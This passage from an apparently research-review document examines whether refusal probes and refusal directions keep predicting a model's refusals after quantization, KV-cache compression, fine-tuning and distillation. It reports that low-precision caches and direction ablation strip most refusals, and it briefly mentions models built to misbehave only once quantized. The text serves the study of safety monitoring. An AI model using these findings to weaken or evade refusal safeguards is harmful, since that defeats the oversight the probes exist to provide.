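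For comparison, they also pruned the models by setting the less important weights to zero. The cosines then ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. This range somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the search usually chose a different layer or token in the pruned models, and directions from different places in a model don't necessarily match.

The direction also still causally affects refusals after quantization. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports that removing it suppressed a large share of refusals at every precision tested. The exact rates are unpublished because they were measured by matching refusal phrases, a method nobody had checked against human labels.

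Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models stay safe because their refusal direction stays the same. However, they measured attack success only in models whose direction had changed, so they didn't test whether their quantized models still refused.

### Good quality scores can hide lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters each. For each combination, Kadadekar measured the quality of ordinary replies and the share of harmful requests the model refused.

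In nine of the quantized models, refusals fell by more than 10 points while quality fell by less than 2 points or improved. The table shows five of these models. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how similar a reply is to a reference answer.

| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
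| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models had this problem, and a company that tests safety only if quality has dropped would probably have released them. Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure. In all 36 pairs, the two measures rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others.

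Checking the refusal direction would not have revealed the loss of refusals either. Its cosine with the original direction was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. This is strong evidence against Chhabra and Khalili's explanation, at least as a complete one, because a model can keep the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts to within about 14° and still answer most harmful prompts.

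Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. In the models that refused less, the remaining refusals were longer and had more varied openings. A score based on four such changes flagged all nine of these models, plus one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized models. Kadadekar chose the score's thresholds using the same 45 models, so the score may do worse on other models.

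Quantization can also be exploited deliberately, by building a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

### Why replies change while the refusal rate stays put

Almost any change to a model's weights alters some replies, which makes a change in refusals hard to measure. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, therefore began with an 8-bit version of each model as a null, a change that shouldn't matter. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, all instruction-tuned. Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then had a larger model judge whether the rest of the reply did what the user asked.

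Running the same weights twice produced identical text. The 8-bit models matched the original model's text on only 7–35% of prompts, and the judge's label changed on 3.0–10.1% of prompts. These label changes mostly cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies moved by only −1.2 to +0.7 points, which is within the noise. At 4 bits, the labels changed on 8.0–18.5% of prompts.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a simple model of such flips. It concerns models that choose the better of two replies, but the same reasoning should apply to a choice between refusing and answering. Let $m$ be the margin by which the original model prefers one option. Quantization adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The decision flips if the error is large enough to cross zero:

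$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

A decision with a margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time, and one with a margin of two standard deviations flips 2% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89–100% of flips had margins below two standard deviations.

If close calls are split about evenly between the two sides, the flips cancel. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B changed 6.4% of its decisions in this test, but 96 of the changes went one way and 94 the other, so its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points.

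The rate shifts when the average error is not zero. Suppose quantization also adds a constant $b$ to every margin, and let $f$ be the density of prompts around a margin of zero. For small $b$, the two quantities are approximately

$$\text{net change in rate} \approx f\,b, \qquad \text{share of labels changed} \approx 0.8\,f\,\sigma$$

A push of $b = 0.3\sigma$ would therefore make the net change more than a third of the share of labels that changed. Kaya found about this ratio in one 4-bit model, where 18% of labels changed and the refusal rate moved by 6 points. Although the push is too small to see on any single prompt, it is clear across several hundred.

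Other experiments confirm that flips are concentrated among close calls. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which one original model was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test but 86–100% of the flips. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the original model's margin alone predicted which decisions would flip with an AUC of 0.72–0.99.

This limits how accurately any probe can predict the reply to a single prompt. If quantization changed 10% of the labels, a probe that was right about all of the original model's replies would be right about only 90% of the quantized model's replies, even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same.

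Much of this uncertainty exists without quantization. When Kaya generated replies with random sampling, two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. The original and 4-bit versions disagreed on 18% and 19%. These prompts supplied a compliant opening for the reply, which creates many cases where the model could easily either refuse or comply. Without that opening, 4-bit quantization changed the labels on only 0.2–3.4% of the same requests.

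A probe's forecasts are most trustworthy for requests that the original model refused or answered by a wide margin. For other requests, it is more sensible to forecast how often the model will refuse than to predict any single reply. Behaviour labels from before quantization will also be wrong for some of the most informative prompts.

To detect a change in the rate, the operator can run both models on the same prompts and compare how many labels change in each direction. If a share $c$ of labels changes among $n$ prompts and there is no real shift, the net change has a standard error of about $\sqrt{c/n}$. With 18% of labels changing, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points for 562 prompts and 8 points for 100, so a test on 100 prompts could easily miss a 6-point shift.

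### Two 4-bit models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya tested each 4-bit model in two settings. In the forced start, described above, the reply already began with eight compliant tokens. In the free start, the model chose how to begin its replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests so that the model won't refuse them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of prompts the model complied with.

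| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start result and Llama-3.2-3B's free-start result were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, but the size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. Human labels gave a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 33 points. The judge and the human labeller disagreed mainly about replies that Kaya's length limit cut off just as they began to comply.

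Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% after. Its label changed from compliance to non-compliance on 54 prompts and the other way on 13. Its 8-bit version showed no significant change.

The 4-bit Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% compared with 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence. A frozen probe that still scored the jailbreak-style requests as harmless would miss the new refusals.

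Replies with a free start are closer to what a refusal probe has to predict, since users normally don't write the start of the model's reply. When Kaya forced the jailbreak replies to begin with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift disappeared. Changes were much smaller for undisguised harmful requests with no forced start, and all three 4-bit models still gave harmful replies to fewer than 5% of them. An operator who tested only these requests would have missed most of Llama's shift.

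### What the altered rounding errors rule out

These shifts could have come from the particular errors that rounding introduced, or from any disturbance of the same size. To find out, Kaya altered the errors. If $W$ is an original weight matrix and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit model uses $W + E$. Kaya built full-precision models with other errors in place of $E$:

- The mirrored model uses $W - E$, so every error points the other way.
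- The shuffled models keep the same error values but move them around within each group of 64 weights.
- The Gaussian models use random noise with the same overall size in each row of the matrix.
- The scaled models use $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$ and $W + 2E$.

For example, if rounding turns a weight of 0.137 into 0.15, the error is 0.013. The mirrored weight is 0.124, the half-error weight is 0.1435 and the double-error weight is 0.163. The table shows how compliance changed in the two cases where the 4-bit model had shifted.

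| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three models) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three models) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If a small error changes compliance roughly linearly, then scaling it by $a$ gives

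$$\text{shift}(a) \approx a\,(g \cdot E)$$

where $g$ measures how sensitive the compliance rate is to each weight. The mirrored error should then reverse the shift and a larger one should increase it, as happened in both models. General damage would behave differently, because it would push compliance the same way whichever sign the error had. Random errors should average out to zero, and the six shuffled and Gaussian models did average only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama.

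Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. All three shuffled Llama models became less compliant, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift. Llama also became 16.0 points less compliant in MXFP4, a different 4-bit format whose errors are almost unrelated to the original ones. Llama may therefore tend to become less compliant under errors with certain statistical properties, whatever their exact pattern, but six random models are too few to settle this.

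An operator can't predict the effect from the number of bits alone. Another common 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither model significantly, and AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Loss of general ability doesn't predict the effect either. MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen's predictions of ordinary text but left its forced-start compliance almost unchanged. Half of the real error barely affected Llama's text predictions, but its compliance fell by 5.8 points.

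The name of the quantization method is not enough to predict how refusal will change. Kaya's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks, while Kadadekar's GPTQ version refused 20.9 points fewer harmful requests. Both results could be right, because the prompts differed and the two versions may have been made with different software and calibration text. Neither result can replace a test of the exact file an operator plans to use.

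### The projection moves even when behaviour does not

In the part of the study most relevant to probes, Kaya took the quantized model's activation for each prompt at the point where generation starts, projected it onto the original model's refusal direction, and compared the result with the original model's projection. The projection is the score of a frozen difference-of-means probe, up to a constant, so the comparison comes close to testing such a probe against the quantized model's behaviour.

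If the score forecasts refusals, it should fall when a model becomes more compliant and rise when it becomes less compliant. The real 4-bit errors moved the score in the expected direction in both models, and the mirrored errors moved the projection the opposite way, but other comparisons did not fit this pattern.

| Model and setting | Error or format | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
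|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Real 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Mirrored | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | Real 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Real 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Twice the real error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | Real 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

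The 4-bit Qwen model's projection fell further in the free start than in the forced start, yet its compliance changed significantly only in the forced start. In Llama, doubling the error caused the largest fall in compliance, but the projection moved in the direction that predicts more compliance. Across all the versions Kaya tested, the rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 for Qwen, which was not significant, and −0.54 for Llama, which was barely significant.

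Harmful replies rose by 6.2 points in one case and stayed level in another, even though the average score fell by similar amounts, 0.80 and 0.61. An operator who saw only the scores would have expected similar changes in behaviour. The score responds to quantization, but also to changes that don't affect refusals.

One possible reason is that the average covers every prompt, while the refusal rate depends on borderline prompts. Refusal may also depend on other directions, or on activations later in the reply. Kaya's analysis is correlational and doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

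It also doesn't show how well the scores rank individual prompts. A probe could still give higher scores to the requests a quantized model refuses, even if its average score predicts the overall refusal rate poorly. A probe trained on behaviour labels might do better than the difference of means, but none of these quantization studies tested one. Until someone does, an operator should count the quantized model's refusals directly.

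### Low-precision attention caches

A server can also lower precision without changing the model's weights. For every token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The server caches these vectors, and storing them at lower precision saves a lot of memory in long conversations.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance after they quantized its KV cache. They tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. No precision they tested below 8 bits was safe for every model.

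Qwen's failure would have been easy to notice, because the model already predicted ordinary text very poorly at 6 bits. Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so its failure would have been harder to notice.

The share of lost refusals counts only changes from refusing to complying, so new refusals on other prompts might offset some of the losses. This can't explain a figure like 90%, but it makes smaller figures harder to interpret without a null like Kaya's.

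The damage depends partly on how the rounding works. If all the numbers in a layer's cache share one scale, the coordinate with the widest range sets the step size. If it spans 30 units, 4-bit rounding has 15 steps of 2 units each, so a coordinate that spans only 1 unit loses nearly all its information. With its own scale, the narrower coordinate would have steps of about 0.07 units. At Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, giving each coordinate its own scale prevented 77% of the lost refusals. Separate scales help less in models where refusal depends on the wide coordinates.

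Storing a model's cache in 8 bits can still make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. On vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one 8-bit floating-point cache format turned 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals into compliance, and a more precise 8-bit format changed 7.1%. In a simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit values changed only 0.2%.

Xu and colleagues' simulations rounded the keys and values before attention used them, so the rounding would also have altered the activations that a probe reads. At the most sensitive layer, the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in one model as in another. A probe's scores could therefore shift much more in some models than in others, although the study did not test frozen probes.

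At 2 bits, some models also stopped distinguishing safe from unsafe requests. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2% to 85%, and it complied with 55% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A new probe trained on activations from the low-precision cache would show whether the model had lost the signal separating safe from unsafe requests or had stopped acting on it.

Cache precision is set on the server, so changing it doesn't alter the model's files. An operator who retests a probe only when those files change would miss this change.

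## After a new version or a distillation

Developers release a chat version or distil a reasoning model to change how the model behaves, not just to save memory as with quantization, and they may train on hundreds of thousands of new examples to do it. A probe trained on the original model can usually still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones afterwards, but it is much more doubtful whether it can predict refusals. Prediction is harder still with reasoning models, because whether they refuse may be determined only after the point where the probe is applied.

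### Four base models and eight successors

In the most direct test, Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest's prompt labels and always tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The table gives the AUC of the frozen probe and of a probe trained on the successor, and shows how far the direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated.

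| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: own | Rotation | Chat: frozen | Chat: own | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

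The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, so none came near the loss of 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop. The true losses could be larger, because the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his XSTest intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts.

A second test set supports the result. It has 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes never trained on. AUC on this set changed by −0.015 to +0.053, and it rose on all four chat models.

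The frozen probes did well partly because refusals were easier to predict in the successors than in the base models. On XSTest, a probe trained on any successor scored higher on that successor than the base model's probe did on the base model. The frozen Llama probe lost only 0.011 after distillation, but it scored 0.033 below a new probe trained on the distilled model. On OR-Bench, the frozen probes scored about 0.06 below newly trained ones on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Retraining can therefore help an operator who still has the labelled prompts, even if the old probe seems to have lost nothing.

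Surprisingly, such heavy training harmed the probes less than Bakker and Louizos's LoRA runs, which used a few hundred examples and lowered probe scores by 0.05 to 0.10 on the same prompts. The most likely reason is that the probes used different tokens. Bakker and Louizos used the last token before the reply, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the request, with no chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness was clearest at the end of the request, so Tsatsos's probes probably detected mostly harmfulness, which further training seems to disturb less. He also chose the best layer for each probe, using only training prompts, whereas Bakker and Louizos averaged over six layers.

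The result therefore does not cover probes that read the template tokens, as most refusal probes do. More fundamentally, the study does not measure whether any model refuses, so a successor model could have answered every unsafe prompt in the test without changing any number in the table.

Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the distilled models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

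### The angle did not predict the loss

The four distilled models had rotations of 30.5° to 35.1° and AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010. The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, were in chat models whose AUC rose by 0.027 and 0.006. Eight successors are too few to rule out a weak relationship between rotation and AUC change, but an operator could not have ranked the losses from the angles alone.

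Tsatsos tested whether distillation affects the safe–unsafe direction more than others by building 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. He made one for each of the 35 ways to split his eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", whether it had a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. The safe–unsafe direction rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safe–unsafe direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for these distilled models and not a sign that distillation affects the safe–unsafe direction in particular.

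The frozen probes also kept more of the separation between the classes than the angle $\theta$ would suggest. The Gaussian formula from the section on testing predicts that the share kept equals $\cos\theta$.

| Distilled model | Share predicted by $\cos\theta$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 95% |

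For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.83 for the frozen probe, but the measured AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.881 for the model's own probe. Part of the rotation was probably orthogonal to the probe's weights, where it could not affect the score. This pattern is tentative because the intervals for single models are wide and the chat models did not consistently show it. Two kept more than predicted, and two kept about as much or less.

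### Thresholds travel badly

Even if a probe still ranks prompts well, its old threshold may not work. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Those thresholds caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which tend to score lower.

Both measurements come from the base models, so no update caused this failure. If the traffic changes at the same time as the model is distilled, either change could explain a low detection rate. Running the old model on the new traffic, where that is still possible, separates the two causes.

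At their default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68%, although AUC had hardly changed. Shire and Kim saw the same kind of failure when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version. The threshold needs rechecking after a new release, even if the AUC looks good.

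### What successors inherit

Post-training is the instruction and preference training that follows the first long phase. It may mostly change how a model uses information it already represents, which could explain why a classifier fitted to one model can still work on another after so much training.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as what the average IQ is in a given occupation. They asked three base models these questions, and the models answered without a jailbreak. They trained linear probes to predict those numerical answers from the activations for a neutral sentence that only named the occupation, country or person. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken.

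For many questions about countries and occupations, the frozen probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did worse on political figures and invented names, where the chat model's own probes were often weak too. The scores were correlations, which, like AUC, ignore any uniform shift in the predictions. The probes predicted the content of answers that the chat models normally withhold, so the experiment is evidence that knowledge survives instruction tuning. It does not test whether a probe can predict when the model will withhold an answer.

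Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied whole activations instead of single properties. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features (here 100 out of 65,536), each ideally standing for a recognisable concept. Autoencoders trained on six base models could still reconstruct the chat models' activations. Switching from base to chat models made reconstruction only about 2–3% worse, less than the roughly 5% worsening from switching from ordinary text to conversations.

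However, on each of the tokens where the base and chat activations diverged most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reuses the base model's features but changes when those features activate, which they call feature drift.

The directions a frozen probe reads still have a meaning in the new model, but different prompts may now activate them. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, researchers listed the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful prompts in the base model, did the same for the chat model, and found only 5 features on both lists. The researchers then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one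 built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%.

Part of this difference may come from the token position where the activations were read. The base model has no chat template, so its features came from a line break after the request, while the chat model's came from the last template token.

### Refusal itself changes more

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared two properties in the same models. One was truthfulness, represented by the direction that separates true statements from false ones. This direction was much the same in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and two chat models built from it: Meta's Instruct release and Tulu-3-SFT, which was trained only to imitate example replies. Probes trained on the base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as probes trained on the Instruct model itself, with differences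 of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points.

By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both chat models. The researchers then tried to control the Instruct model's refusals with each direction, removing it on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
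|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction was almost useless, while the one from Tulu-3-SFT worked fairly well, although neither chat model descends from the other. This suggests that a refusal direction is more likely to transfer between two chat versions than from a base model to a chat model.

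However, the base direction was a poor candidate. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, which left little refusal behavior to search for, and removing the direction lowered that rate only to 17%. The direction also had an effect outside the base model, since adding it to Tulu-3-SFT made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

The training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways. One was plain imitation of example replies. The second added a written explanation, before each reply, of why the request was safe or harmful. The third, called ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. (ORPO needed a somewhat different dataset, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.)

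All three methods changed the refusal direction from the base model's, and each produced a different one. The imitation and ORPO directions were the most similar, and training with explanations produced the most distinct direction in every model family. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the imitation and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72, which means the angle between them grew from about 37° to 44°. Sampling error explains little of this difference, because recomputing a Gemma direction from resampled prompts gave cosines above 0.9.

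The parts of the model that produced refusals changed too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusals was an attention head at layer 30 after imitation, and the MLP at layer 31 after training with explanations. So the best layer for a probe may differ between two chat models that share a base.

The behavioural differences matter more for a refusal probe. The table gives the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that each model refused.

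| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Imitation | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Imitation with explanations | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Suppose a probe from base Gemma correctly scored all 250 prompts as safe on every successor. It would miss 2 refusals by the model trained with explanations and 90 by the model trained on plain imitation. These counts are somewhat noisy. Nguyen and colleagues found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same ORPO model, but that variation is far too small to explain a gap of 88.

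### The same two models, 24° apart or nearly unrelated

Tsatsos compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version using a difference of means, and so did Du, Li and colleagues. Tsatsos found a rotation of 24°, while Du, Li and colleagues found almost no similarity. Both used prompt labels, so the labels alone can't explain why the results differ.

Differences in how the two studies selected and tested the direction can explain their different results. Tsatsos read the request itself, chose the layer where the direction best separated the prompts, and tested whether the old probe still separated them. Du, Li and colleagues searched for the direction that best controlled refusals, and tested whether the old one still controlled them. Their search could also pick a different layer or token position in each model, which lowers the cosine even if the direction at each location hasn't changed. The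 studies also used different prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest, while Du, Li and colleagues compared AdvBench with Alpaca, which a word counter can separate far more easily than XSTest's two classes.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. A base model already represents whether a prompt is harmful, whether a statement is true and what a withheld answer contains, and probes for these properties often still work on its successors. What a model refuses, and which direction controls refusal, depend much more on its later training.

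None of these studies trained a probe on one chat version's actual refusals and tested it on the next version's refusals. So far, the evidence supports reusing an old probe as a harm detector after a new release, but not as a predictor of refusals.

### Directions that persist without being needed

An old refusal direction can also remain active after the model has stopped depending on it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained a model over ten rounds to give it several independent ways to refuse. In each round they found a direction that controlled refusals, blocked it and all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. They then tested the ten directions one at a time in the final model.

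| Model | Directions that cut compliance with harmless requests below 80% | Below 10% | Directions significantly more active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

In Llama, the first five directions responded clearly to harmful prompts, with average cosines of 0.07–0.08, compared with at most 0.03 for harmless ones. The last five stayed near zero, so at least three of the eight "significant" directions respond too weakly to be much use to a probe. The first direction came from the model before any of this training, so the original refusal signal was still readable after all ten rounds.

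But the model's refusals no longer depended on it. Removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. Two kinds of jailbreak weakened the response along the first two directions by 53–58%, yet the model gave harmful replies to at most 1.5% of those prompts. A probe based on the original direction would give these prompts lower refusal scores even though the model still resisted them. This is an extreme case, because ordinary updates aren't designed to build backup mechanisms, but it shows that a direction can survive training and stop predicting behaviour well.

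### Reasoning models can decide after the probe has read

Most refusal probes read at the last prompt token. An ordinary chat model starts its reply right after that token, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the chain of thought affects whether a model refuses. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

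A probe at the last prompt token gives a prompt the same score whichever chain follows. If the model refuses that prompt with probability $p$, the best possible prediction is right with probability

$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

The researchers looked more closely at prompts whose compliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If each reply either fully refuses or fully complies, and $p$ is the share that comply, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $p$ must lie between about 25% and 75%. Even a perfect probe at the end of the prompt would therefore mispredict roughly a quarter or more of the replies. These prompts were unusual. Many others led to the same outcome every time, and a probe at the end of the prompt could still be accurate for those.

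On 32 of these prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted the reasoning from successive sentences to see when the outcome became fixed. The outcome became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but the first sentence was often enough to fix it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For a request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if its reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, but refused in all 15 trials if the reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it.

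This is one of the distilled models on which Tsatsos's frozen probe kept an AUC of about 0.90. The probe may well score the identity-theft request as harmful every time, but its score can't predict which sentence the model will write next.

The two openings had much the same effect on the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which has a different base but the same teacher. Both models may have learned this behavior from DeepSeek-R1. If so, their refusals depend partly on a model that played no part in training the base model's probe.

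In poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe that reads the middle of the chain of thought would predict many refusals that never come. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked a probe's refusal score token by token. In these models, the score for harmful requests rose to a level comparable with that of well-aligned models and stayed there for most of the reasoning. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied. Qwen3-Thinking and other better-aligned models had little or no such drop.

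Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling these brought the attack success rate below 10%, so the heads affect behaviour. Their interpretation of the score is less certain, because the refusals used to train the probe came from harmful requests and the other examples came from ordinary conversations. A high score may therefore mean only that the model recognises harm. The drop would then be another case of a model recognising harm without acting on it.

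Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Changing the reasoning budget can therefore alter what a model refuses even when its weights stay the same, so it calls for the same checks as a new version.

Later readings generally seem to help. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), linear probes predicted whether a reasoning model's final answer would be safe. Their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose steadily from about 50 out of 100 before any reasoning to 75–80 once the reasoning was complete. F1 depends on how common each outcome is, so a score of 50 does not necessarily mean the probes were guessing.

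For a distilled reasoning model, the operator should sample several complete replies to each prompt and record the share that are refusals, since a single reply may depend on how it happens to begin. The operator can then train a new probe at the end of the reasoning, using each reply's own label. This probe runs too late to save the compute spent on reasoning, but it can still flag a likely refusal before the user sees an answer.

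## Predicting which probes will fail, and repairing them

A company with several probes and many customised copies of a model may not have time to retest every probe after every update. Duan used the results of his benchmark to train a predictor of which probes will lose accuracy. He then looked for the repair that needed the fewest resources for the probes that did.

### Predicting accuracy loss before a retest

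The predictor estimates how much AUC a frozen probe will lose, and all its inputs are available before anyone runs the updated model. Some inputs identify the model, the update, the layer and what the probe detects. Others record how well the probe worked on the original model, including its AUC and detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The rest describe the original model's activations, including how far apart the two classes are compared with the spread within each class.

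Fine-tuning damages probes more than quantization does, and privacy probes lose more than refusal-compliance probes, so a simple table of past averages already predicts a good deal. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight such tables. One lists the average loss for each combination of update, layer and monitor. When a table had no entry for a case, he used a broader average.

He left out one group of results at a time, trained the predictor on the rest, and predicted the losses in the missing group. The scores below are Spearman correlations, which compare the predicted order of the losses with the real one. A perfect match scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.

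| Group left out | Best lookup table | Predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

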